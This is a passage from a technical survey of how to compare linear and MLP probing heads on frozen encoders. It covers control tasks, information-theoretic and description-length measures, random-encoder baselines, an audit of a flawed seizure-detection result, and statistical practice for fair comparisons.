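The large MLP beats the linear head by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it is much better at memorising. It has about 1.07 million parameters, compared with 46,000 for the linear head, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this extra capacity may explain its small lead. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's score on the real task by just 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such heads, but it didn't reliably make the MLPs more selective.

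The linear head also memorised many of the arbitrary tags, getting 71.2% of them right, so even a linear head's accuracy on the real task may depend partly on recognising individual words.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a larger head's gain is spurious. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3% and a simpler bilinear head reached 89.0%. The MLP scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang still conclude that the simpler head can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

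Control accuracy also depends on the encoder, which makes it harder to use as a measure of the head. The same MLP design reached 95.5% on random tags with an untrained recurrent layer over ELMo's word vectors, 92.8% with ELMo's first layer and 88.2% with its second. A word is easier to recognise in some vectors than in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

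Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also doubt that a good probe should be bad at memorising, because learning words is part of learning a language. They add that the ideal classifier for the control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag it saw in training for each word and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Selectivity therefore favours heads that are bad at memorising words, even though this is a legitimate part of the real task.

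Control tasks remain common. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. The survey describes the control as giving random labels to inputs, but in Hewitt and Liang's version each word also keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so accuracy on new text can measure memorisation. If each occurrence got its own random tag, no head could beat chance on new text, however well it memorised the training examples.

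Researchers can also randomise the representation instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent if properly randomised. A single random draw can still mislead. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that a control with random labels and one with random directions differed more in spread than in average, so it scaled its results by each control's spread.

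### Can an encoder add information about the label?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between reading the label and learning the task. They measure how much an embedding $z$ reveals about a label $y$ by their mutual information,

$$I(y;z) = H(y) - H(y \mid z).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the average number of bits it takes to state the label without seeing the embedding, and $H(y \mid z)$ is the number it still takes afterwards. The second quantity is unknown, but a head's expected log loss, in bits, can never be lower. Therefore

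$$I(y;z) \ge H(y) - \text{expected log loss of the head}.$$

The head with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, so they recommend the best-performing head available, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues go on to argue that an encoder's vectors can't contain more information about the label than the input does, just as a later layer can't contain more than an earlier one. If different sentences always get different vectors, which is almost certain with real-valued numbers, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do. This would also be true of most untrained networks, so mutual information can't show what pretraining achieved. They accept this, and suggest that researchers should instead define how easy the information is to extract.

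Their experiments show how far a real head can be from the ideal one. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vector also identifies the word, so it contains at least as much information about the word's part of speech. But the estimate of that information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, even though they trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best on validation data. The heads had too few labels to extract all the information, so even the best available head's score depends on more than the encoder.

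Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that depends on who is reading. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of classifiers, such as all linear heads. They define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f(y \mid z)\bigr], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(z \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid z),$$

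where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest expected loss without any input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

The exclusive-or example with "good", "bad" and "not" shows the difference in numbers, with the four phrases equally common.

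| Features | Mutual information | Usable by a linear head | Usable by an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $x_1, x_2, x_1x_2$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An encoder that computes the product adds no information under Pimentel and colleagues' measure, but it adds one bit under Xu and colleagues' measure with linear heads. The two results don't conflict, and the second is closer to what most people mean when they credit an encoder.

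Usable information also gives a precise meaning to the gap between two heads. The MLP's value minus the linear head's value is the additional information about the label that becomes usable with a hidden layer. Since a wide enough MLP can reproduce any linear head, the true gap can't be negative, and a measured gap below zero reflects estimation error.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on that error. The bound is larger for more complex families and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples, so quadrupling the labels would halve it. The measure is in bits, which makes it easy to compare inputs, and researchers can also compute it for single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single example is negative when the classifier would have done better by ignoring the input.

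But the definition assumes that the best head in the family is already known. An encoder that lets a linear head learn a task from 100 labels can therefore have the same usable information as one that requires 100,000.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) include the effort of learning in their measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a classifier gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob also needs the classifier, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it.

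The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. She and Bob then train identical heads on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain after each block until Bob has everything. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y_j \mid z_j)},$$

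where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks and $p_{b-1}$ is the probability from the head trained on the first $b-1$ blocks.

Suppose a head is trained on 1,000 two-class labels and, once it has learned the task, gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. Each label after that point takes 0.152 bits to encode. If the head learns the task from the first 100 labels, at 1 bit each, the total is $100 + 900 \times 0.152 \approx 237$ bits. With another encoder, it might need 500 labels, for a total of 576 bits. Both heads end up equally accurate, but the first encoder made the task easier to learn.

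Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which, unlike the online code, counts the bits needed to describe the weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights that don't have to be precise. The two codes gave similar results on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. The table uses the online code and an MLP with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
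|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the head was more accurate with random tags than with real ones. But the random tags took 75% more bits to encode, because the head needed more examples to learn them. The variational code also removes unnecessary units. The head for the first ELMo layer started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers and kept 55 and 35 for real tags, but 272 and 260 for random ones.

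Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags under eight of ten head designs, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. Changing the random seed was enough to reverse the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers by accuracy, but not by description length.

Voita and Titov ran a second test with a copy of ELMo that kept its word vectors but had random weights above them. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% with the trained first layer and 95.7% with the random one, and the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. They argue that accuracy understates the difference. Part of the reason is that two accuracies near 100% look similar, but the random encoder made almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%), a larger ratio than that between the code lengths.

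The two codes didn't always rank the encoders the same way either. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random encoder's second layer than for the trained encoder's (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), but the online code was longer (65 against 55).

Both codes are still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). They are better suited to studying encoders than to choosing a classifier, because someone with 10,000 labels has little reason to care how well a head would have done with the first 100.

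### Untrained encoders and hand-built features

A random-encoder control compares the pretrained encoder with a frozen copy that has the same architecture but random weights. If both get an equally well-fitted head, any advantage of the pretrained encoder must come from pretraining. A raw-input baseline tests whether an encoder is necessary by replacing it with a simple description of the input, such as word counts or the spectrograms in the speech study.

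A linear head can score well even on features from an untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear head tagged 96.3% of words correctly using an untrained recurrent layer, compared with 97.2% using ELMo's first layer. The untrained layer took ELMo's word vectors as input and passed on enough information to identify most tags.

Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, combined the two controls on brain recordings made with electrodes on the scalp. They compared 23 pretrained encoders with random copies on 34 datasets, giving each pair the same type of attention-pooling head and choosing its settings separately. The scores are Cohen's kappa,

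$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Task family | Gain in kappa from pretraining |
|---|---|
| Stages of sleep | +0.162 |
| Clinical classification | +0.105 |
| Responses to flickering images | +0.055 |
| Imagined movements | +0.029 |
| Brief responses to single events | −0.002 |
| Average | +0.070 |

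They then gave both heads in every pair the same hand-built features, mainly the strength of each frequency and how the channels vary together. The average gain from pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002 and was within 0.02 of zero in all five families.

The encoders had apparently learned much the same information as the hand-built features contain. A user without those features would still gain 0.162 on sleep stages from pretraining. As with the film reviews, how much pretraining adds depends on what the classifier already has. There were exceptions, such as the encoder REVE, which kept a gain of 0.066 on brief responses even with the hand-built features.

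Another experiment suggests why the overlap was so large. The team pretrained a small encoder on recordings after scrambling the timing of the waves but keeping the strength of each frequency and the relations between channels. On real recordings, the encoder reached a kappa of 0.349, compared with 0.347 after pretraining on the originals and 0.146 with random weights. But when the team trained an ordinary supervised network on scrambled recordings of brief responses, its kappa fell from 0.341 to zero. The encoder seems to have learned mostly about frequencies and channel relations during pretraining, while classifying brief responses requires timing.

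Copies with random weights also help when comparing encoders. On one dataset of imagined movements, REVE beat another encoder, EEG-DINO, by 0.18. Pretraining had added about 0.05 to each encoder's score, so the gap was about as large with random weights.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues keep the encoders frozen because training them on the task's labels would mix what they learned from the labels with what they learned in pretraining. In a check on one encoder, fine-tuning raised the pretrained version's score by 0.05 and the random version's by 0.06, so the gap between them stayed similar.

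### The same head on word counts

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, the CLIP study mentioned earlier, shows why a baseline needs the same choice of heads as the encoder. It trained heads to name the spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" or "behind", then tested them on captions where that word had been replaced. The score is the share of edited captions for which the heads named the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected by chance.

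| Input | Linear head | MLP head | MLP minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 | −0.141 |
| CLIP text encoder, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | +0.169 |
| CLIP text encoder, last layer | 0.066 | 0.086 | +0.020 |

Layer 2 does far worse than word counts with linear heads, but the two are almost equal with MLPs. The MLP's success at layer 2 therefore isn't evidence that the layer encodes anything beyond the words in the caption.

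The MLP lowered the score on word counts, probably because it overfitted. There were only about 1,200 training captions, and word counts form long vectors that are mostly zeros. If the MLP's score on word counts had been the only baseline for every encoder layer's MLP score, it would have been too easy to beat.

At the last layer, CLIP's caption vector did worse than word counts with either head, by 0.293 with linear heads and 0.132 with MLPs. The choice of vector mattered even more. The main experiments used the vector of the token that ends the caption. Averaging all the tokens raised the linear score only from 0.070 to 0.093 (averaged over five splits of the data), but using the relation word's own tokens gave 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938. The word was still easy to identify inside the encoder, so the caption vector's low score doesn't apply to the encoder's whole output.

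### When the encoder, the readout and the labels all change

In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill (2025) compared two ways of sorting short texts into two to four classes. One was penalised logistic regression on embeddings from Llama 2 7B, a small language model with downloadable weights. The other was GPT-4, a strong benchmark when they ran the tests in late 2023, which they prompted without any labelled examples. Logistic regression with 100 labels averaged 80% over 17 tasks, and GPT-4 averaged 77%.

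This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two systems, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 has the better representation, because the systems differ in their language model, how they produce an answer and how they use labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable “tens-of-shot” classifiers* (2024), includes other combinations that partly separate these factors.

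| System | Labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, own answer | 0 | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B, own answer | 0 | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, logistic regression | 100 | 80% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, logistic regression | 100 | 75% |
| BGE embeddings, logistic regression | 100 | 73% |

GPT-4's own answers scored 15 points higher than Llama 2's. Logistic regression on Llama 2's embeddings scored 18 points higher than Llama 2's own answers, but this gain combines the effect of training on labels with that of better access to the model's internal vectors. With the same classifier and number of labels, Llama 2's embeddings beat those of the two dedicated embedding models by 5 and 7 points. The table doesn't include logistic regression on GPT-4's internal vectors, which could have scored highest.

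Two tasks also account for all of logistic regression's average lead over GPT-4. With 100 labels, GPT-4 was more accurate on 11 of the 17 tasks, but logistic regression led by 25 points on detecting clickbait and by 30 on identifying attitudes to atheism.

Part of the score comes from the prompt. Buckmann and Hill put each text inside a question, such as whether a tweet is ironic, before computing the embedding. Llama 2's embeddings usually worked better with these instructions. On two datasets, using prompts with little or no instruction lowered the score by 10 to 20 points when the training set was small. The question probably makes the model start computing the answer before logistic regression is applied to the embedding. The same instructions didn't help the dedicated embedding models and often made them worse.

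### Shortcuts in the dataset

If a linear head does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the features predicts the label in data like these. But the head may rely on something that only tends to accompany the label, and the encoder may not use the information itself. The second Othello study tested for this second possibility by changing the network's vectors and checking whether its moves changed.

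The nouns in the CLIP captions can suggest the relation by themselves, because a cup, for example, is usually on a table. In one test set of 242 captions, the linear head on CLIP's last layer gave the correct relation for 50. When only the relation word was changed, the head gave the old answer for 35 of those 50 captions and the new relation for only four, so most of its correct answers evidently didn't depend on the relation word.

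The study also tested whether CLIP's caption vector preserves word order, by swapping the two nouns in a caption so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat". Word counts can't distinguish such pairs. A linear head on the last layer told original captions from swapped ones 57.4% of the time, against 50% for chance. Even this small success may come from a shortcut, because the original order is usually more plausible and the head could be detecting plausibility.

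## What makes the comparison fair?

A comparison of heads is fair when all heads use the same features, are tuned with the same effort, and are tested on examples from people or sources that were absent from training. Small lapses can produce large false gains. For example, a recent seizure-detection method seemed to beat a plain linear head by 36 points of AUROC, but the lead disappeared once two researchers corrected how the code loaded and read the encoders.

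### The seizure-detection audit

Dani and Liebe (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, looked for a way to adapt encoders of brain recordings (EEG) to a new hospital with little compute. They took two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod, and continued pretraining only the last block on unlabelled recordings from the new dataset. Then they froze the encoder and trained a linear head. On CHB-MIT, a set of recordings from children with epilepsy, adaptation raised AUROC (times 100) from 46.9 to 83.1 for BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod. Dani and Liebe concluded that the original frozen features failed to capture rare events such as seizures.

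In November 2026, Johny and Sankoorikal ran the released code, wrote their own version of it and found two faults (*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*).

By default, the plain linear head and the "adapted" encoder don't start from the same weights. The linear head uses a pretrained encoder, but the code loads pretrained weights for the adaptation step only if the user sets a particular configuration option, and none of the released files sets it. The adapted encoder therefore starts from random weights, which helped BIOT. A linear head scored 90.1 on the test patients with a completely untrained BIOT and 55.0 with the pretrained one. Adapting the untrained encoder's last block barely changed its score, to 90.2, so the apparent gain from adaptation came from the difference between random and pretrained features.

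The second fault affects CBraMod, an encoder whose last layer turns each token's vector back into a piece of signal. This layer is needed only for pretraining. CBraMod's own classification code removes it, but the released code kept it and passed its output to the head. The released code also left dropout on, so the "frozen" encoder gave a different vector each time it processed the same recording. The table shows the effect of each mistake when CBraMod started from its pretrained weights.

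| Input to the linear head | Dropout | Frozen | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction layer | on | 65.36 | 74.04 | +8.67 |
| Reconstruction layer | off | 83.29 | 85.35 | +2.06 |
| Encoder's own output | on | 87.12 | 87.53 | +0.40 |
| Encoder's own output | off | 92.00 | 92.02 | +0.01 |

With both faults corrected, the gains were −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to 2.6) and +0.01 for CBraMod (−0.02 to 0.04). Frozen CBraMod scored well above the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe reported for the adapted version.

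Johny and Sankoorikal couldn't verify which settings produced the published numbers, and no configuration they tried reproduced all of them. But the default code gave BIOT a gain of 34.2 points, close to the published 36.2, so the first fault is a likely explanation for that result.

### Two test patients and an unfinished linear head

The first fault was hard to notice because all the test recordings came from two patients. Pretrained BIOT scored 41.2 on one and 64.0 on the other, while untrained BIOT scored 97.0 and 86.1. When Johny and Sankoorikal tested on each of five groups of patients in turn, the advantage of starting from random weights fell from 35.8 points to 0.2, with an interval from −16.8 to 17.1. They corrected the labels at the same time, but in a separate check with new training labels and the original two test patients, the advantage was still 30.9 points.

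Those labels also had problems. The standard preprocessing marks a ten-second window as a seizure only if a seizure starts or ends inside it, so 70 of the 114 regular test windows with seizure activity were labeled normal. It also cuts extra overlapping windows around each seizure, and these made up 206 of the 252 positive test examples. At least 14 papers use this protocol.

Another weakness was that ten epochs at one fixed learning rate were often too few to train a linear head on BIOT's raw features. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore saved the features and repeated the main comparisons with tuned linear heads. For each version of the encoder, they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, trained for up to 500 epochs, and used validation data to choose the combination and the stopping point.

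On Siena, a second seizure dataset with 14 patients, tuning raised frozen BIOT from 51.3 to 73.6 and reduced the gain from adaptation from 9.2 points to 1.7. Before tuning, adapting BIOT on random noise instead of brain recordings produced 7.6 of those 9.2 points. Adaptation seems to have made the features easier for a poorly trained head to use without adding much information about seizures.

Across 18 related comparisons with tuned heads, the effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. In 12 of them, the data were precise enough to conclude that the true effect is within 3 points of zero. The other six are unresolved, and the interval for the largest effect runs from −1.0 to 12.3. Smaller benefits are therefore still possible. Johny and Sankoorikal also didn't test Dani and Liebe's other two datasets.

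This comparison is between an adapted encoder and a frozen one, each with a linear head, rather than between a linear head and an MLP. But the same mistakes can also create a gap between two heads on one encoder. In the released code, the default head for CBraMod is an MLP with 64.4 million parameters, 13 times as many as the encoder. On the faulty input, the reconstruction layer's output with dropout on, this MLP scored 85.0 and a linear head 64.4 (averages of two seeds), a 20-point advantage for the MLP. On the encoder's own output with dropout off, the linear head reached 92.0, and the effects that Johny and Sankoorikal report imply about 91.7 for the MLP. The linear head probably did poorly on the reconstruction layer because that layer's outputs are tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the head makes little progress in ten epochs.

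### The same features, saved once

A comparison that isolates the effect of flexibility must give both heads the same vector, from the same layer with the same pooling. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in input could be mistaken for an effect of the head. The simplest safeguard is to run the encoder once, with dropout off, and save the output. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, did this with three encoders of retinal photographs, so every training run for a given encoder used identical vectors.

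Saved vectors can still be the wrong ones, so it helps to reproduce a known result first. When Johny and Sankoorikal fine-tuned their copy of BIOT on CHB-MIT, it reached an AUROC of 0.8753, and the encoder's developers had published 0.8752. A failed check can reveal a possible setup problem. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, got an AUROC of 61.2 from a CT scan encoder for which others had reported 75.1. They suspected a configuration problem and reported both numbers.

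If the best layer or pooling differs between heads, researchers can select them separately for each head, provided that they consider the same options for both and select using only validation data. The comparison then shows which complete system works better, but it no longer isolates the effect of the head.

### Scaling without the test data

The means and standard deviations used to standardise an embedding should come from the training examples alone. If they come from the whole dataset, the test inputs influence the classifier. This leakage is usually small when training and test data are similar. It matters more when the test data come from a new hospital or microphone, because the scaling then removes part of the shift that the test is supposed to measure. The same rule applies to PCA and any other preprocessing fitted to data. In cross-validation, the estimates should be recomputed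 from the training portion of each split.

The overall size of the embedding can also change the result, even though it contains no information about the classes. Suppose every vector $z$ is multiplied by a positive number $c$. Dividing the weights by $c$ gives exactly the same scores,

$$\frac{w}{c}\cdot (c\,z) = w \cdot z ,$$

so every flat boundary that was available before is still available. But the fitting procedure may not reach it. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, changes the weights by steps of roughly fixed size, so the scores move about $c$ times as fast on the enlarged vectors. A fixed penalty also becomes weaker. With the same $\lambda$, enlarging the vectors 25 times has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 625.

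Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, compared pretrained encoders with an untrained one. These encoders produce a vector for each member of a network, such as a paper in a citation graph or a computer scientist in the Coauthor CS dataset. They made the comparison first on the original vectors and then after matching the vectors' average length across encoders, which made the untrained encoder's vectors 24 to 26 times as long.

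| Linear head | Untrained | Pretrained | Gain | Gain after matching lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of Adam | 82.25% | 91.85% | 9.60 | 1.24 |
| Standardised features, 100 steps | 89.24% | 91.50% | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Standardised, penalty tuned | 90.87% | 92.23% | 1.36 | 1.35 |

Multiplying the vectors by a constant raised the untrained encoder's score from 82.25% to 90.60% and changed no other score, which removed more than eight points of the apparent gain over that encoder. The same error can occur when comparing heads, because features with small values can affect an MLP and a linear head differently when both train for 100 steps.

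Standardising isn't always the best choice. On three citation networks, the average pretrained encoder beat a set of simple word-based features when the head standardised each column. It lost on all three when a method that rescales each row could be chosen instead, based on validation data. The two methods also fitted the classifier differently, so scaling may not explain the whole reversal. A sensible approach is to include scaling options in the search for every head.

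### Equal tuning effort

Equal tuning means having a comparable chance of finding good settings for each head. Using the same settings for every head doesn't achieve this, because a learning rate that suits an MLP may leave a linear head undertrained.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tuned their heads well when comparing pretrained and random EEG encoders. They ran the same search for both heads in a pair and let each keep its own best settings. With two kinds of head, the lists of settings will differ, since logistic regression has no hidden width, but both searches can still use the same number of trials and the same validation data.

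Tuning can change scores by more than the typical gap between heads. Wald and colleagues trained several heads for each CT encoder, with different learning rates and ways of pooling the tokens, and kept the one that scored best on validation data. Most of the existing encoders they tested reached an AUROC above 80, compared with about 75 in the original papers. Some of the pooling methods used attention, so part of this improvement may come from better access to the tokens. In Lafrance's study, gains of about 41 points over an untuned linear head mostly disappeared when the comparison included tuned classifiers.

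A search may still be too narrow if the best setting it finds is at the edge of the range, because a better one may lie beyond it. In the seizure audit, 864 of the 1,010 selected heads had a learning rate or weight decay at the edge of the grid, even after Johny and Sankoorikal widened the search. They report this and don't describe the heads as optimal.

A larger search is also more likely to pick a setting that did well by luck. The winning setting's validation score therefore overstates its performance, especially for the head with more trials. A fair final score requires data that played no part in the choice.

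### A linear head trained to convergence

Logistic regression has one best solution for a given penalty, so there is no good reason to stop training before reaching it. Stopping early adds error that comes from neither the features nor the linear boundary. The seizure audit shows how large this error can be. It compared three linear heads on the same frozen BIOT embeddings, using the original two test patients. The briefly trained head scored 55.0 on raw features and 79.1 with the same training on standardised features, while logistic regression with standardised features and a tuned penalty scored 84.0.

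An MLP compared with the first of these heads could have gained almost 30 points just by matching a well-fitted linear one.

Convergence is easy to check because the gradient of the penalised loss is zero at the minimum, so a solver should continue until every entry of the gradient is very small. Johny and Sankoorikal required the largest entry to be below $10^{-5}$, with the loss averaged over examples, and all 840 of their logistic regressions met this condition. When they refitted the 120 selected heads with a stricter stopping rule, every validation AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points. Of the eight adaptation effects they measured with these heads, five were equivalent to zero within 3 points and none was a demonstrated improvement.

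Without a suitable penalty, longer training can make a linear head worse. On CiteSeer, a citation network with only 20 training labels per class, Copetti and colleagues found that linear heads with little or no penalty scored 55.7% to 60.6%, while those with tuned penalties scored 66.3% to 66.7%. The untuned heads overfitted the training labels. A converged linear head is a fair baseline only if its penalty was chosen using validation data.

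### Splits by patient, speaker or source

Two windows from one patient's recording share a skull, electrodes and medication. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a head can classify the test window correctly from features that identify the patient. The measured accuracy then overstates how well the head will do on new patients. An MLP may benefit more from this leak because it is better at memorising, so the leak can change the ranking of heads as well as their scores. All examples from one patient, speaker, document or camera should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

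The grouping of cases by patient needs checking by hand. In CHB-MIT, cases 1 and 21 come from the same child. The standard protocol puts case 1 in the training set and case 21 in the validation set, which gives an advantage in validation to heads that have learned features specific to this child. Johny and Sankoorikal kept the two cases together in their new splits.

A harder test uses data from an entirely new source. Poyrazer and colleagues trained identical MLP heads on three frozen encoders to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a referral, using retinal photographs from India. In cross-validation, the encoders were nearly tied, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.985. On photographs from a French hospital, the AUROCs were 0.915, 0.745 and 0.697. The study compares encoders, but two heads that nearly tie on familiar data could also differ widely on data from a new source.

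Calibration was also worse on the French photographs. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.014 to 0.022 on the Indian photographs, but with the same temperatures the error was 0.086 to 0.149 on the French ones. If a head is chosen for its calibrated probabilities, its calibration is worth measuring on a new source too.

### Several seeds and several splits

An MLP's score can vary with the random seed, and training with three to five seeds gives an idea of the spread. A converged logistic regression gives the same score with every seed, so five identical scores count as one measurement. Treating them as five independent results would make the comparison look more precise than it is.

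Averaging the predictions of several MLPs usually improves accuracy. Poyrazer and colleagues averaged predictions over five seeds in each fold, which was fair because all their heads were MLPs. Comparing such an average with a single logistic regression would favour the MLP, unless the five networks are counted as one head that needs more compute. The usual alternative is to score each seed separately and average the scores.

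Varying the random seed doesn't show how much a result depends on the choice of test examples. In the seizure audit, BIOT's advantage from random weights had an interval of 33.0 to 38.5 across five seeds on the original two patients. With five groups of test patients, the advantage was close to zero. More seeds would have made the first result look more certain without showing whether it held for other patients.

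Even repeating a run on another computer can change a score. Copetti and colleagues found that changing the number of processor threads changed one result by up to 2.2 points, because the search selected a different penalty for nearly identical embeddings.

### Metric, difficulty and cost

The task has to be hard enough that one head can make fewer errors than another, and the metric has to reflect the errors that matter. Only 1.5% of the CHB-MIT test windows are labeled as seizures, so a classifier that never predicts a seizure is 98.5% accurate.

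Metrics can disagree sharply. In one of the audit's runs, BIOT reached an AUROC of 87.4 but a balanced accuracy of 50.1, which is chance level. The head ranked the windows well but put nearly all of them on the same side of the 50% threshold. In another check, stopping training at the peak of balanced accuracy rather than the peak of AUROC changed 11 of 52 verdicts. Choosing the metric before seeing results keeps researchers from picking the one that favours the head they prefer.

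A useful report gives each head's tuning time, time per prediction and storage alongside its accuracy, because a small gain in accuracy may require much more time or storage. Tuning over 30 settings and five splits takes 150 training runs for logistic regression and 450 for an MLP trained with three seeds. Heads that read every token also need more storage. In the earlier example of an image encoder with 196 patches of width 768, storing one vector per image takes about 3 gigabytes for a million images, while storing all the patch vectors takes about 600. Parameter counts can mislead. For example, adapting CBraMod changes only 9% of its parameters, but the default head in the released code is 13 times as large as the whole encoder.

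### A paired test on 1,000 items

Suppose a linear head gets 90.0% of 1,000 test items right and an MLP gets 91.0%. Both heads classify the same items, so the informative items are the ones they classify differently.

| | MLP right | MLP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head right | 870 | 30 |
| Linear head wrong | 40 | 60 |

Write $b = 30$ for the items that only the linear head gets right and $c = 40$ for those that only the MLP gets right. With $n$ items in all, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

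$$d = \frac{c-b}{n} = 1.0 \text{ point}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}\,} \approx 0.84 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is $1.0 \pm 1.96 \times 0.84$, or about −0.6 to 2.6 points. It includes zero, so the data don't show that the MLP is better. They don't show that the heads are equally good either, because a true lead of two points would also fit.

McNemar's test uses the same 70 disagreements. If the heads were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either head, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur about 28% of the time. This split is therefore no reason to prefer the MLP.

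Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to −1.6 to 3.6, as if the two accuracies came from separate sets of 1,000 items. A study should therefore save each head's prediction for every item, because the disagreements can't be reconstructed from the two accuracies alone.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent, but images of two eyes from the same patient are not. In the French retinal data, the correlation between the two eyes' disease grades was 0.84. If the heads' errors were as strongly correlated, the 1,744 photographs would provide only about as much information as 950 independent ones. Poyrazer and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole patients. The procedure draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's images, recalculates the difference and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting differences form the interval.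 This method also works for AUROC and calibration error, which can't be compared using a simple table of disagreements.

### Equivalence needs its own test

The difference between two heads may fail to reach statistical significance just because the test set is small. To conclude that the heads are equivalent, a researcher first has to choose a margin $m$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One test has to rule out a true difference of $-m$ or lower, and the other a true difference of $+m$ or higher, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between $-m$ and $+m$.

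In the example with 1,000 items, the 90% interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. This establishes that the heads are equivalent within 3 points, but not within 2 or 1. If the observed difference stayed at one point, adding items would never establish equivalence within 1 point, because the upper end of the interval would stay above 1.

The choice of margin affected the seizure results just as much. Twelve of the 18 comparisons were equivalent within 3 points, six within 2 and only two within 1. Johny and Sankoorikal say that 3 points is a threshold for analysis with no clinical justification. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used a margin of 0.02 in Cohen's kappa and put it in context by comparison with the gain from pretraining, which was ten times as large in one of their experiments. For a deployed classifier, the margin could be based on the number of extra errors that staff could handle.

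Detecting a small difference between two heads, or ruling one out, takes many test items. If the heads again disagree on 7% of items, a researcher needs about 5,500 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point lead, and about 6,000 for the same chance of showing equivalence within one point when the heads are truly equal.

A difference can also be real but negligible. If the interval ran from 0.2 to 0.8 points, the MLP would be better than the linear head and still equivalent to it within 1 point.

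### Correcting for overlapping training sets

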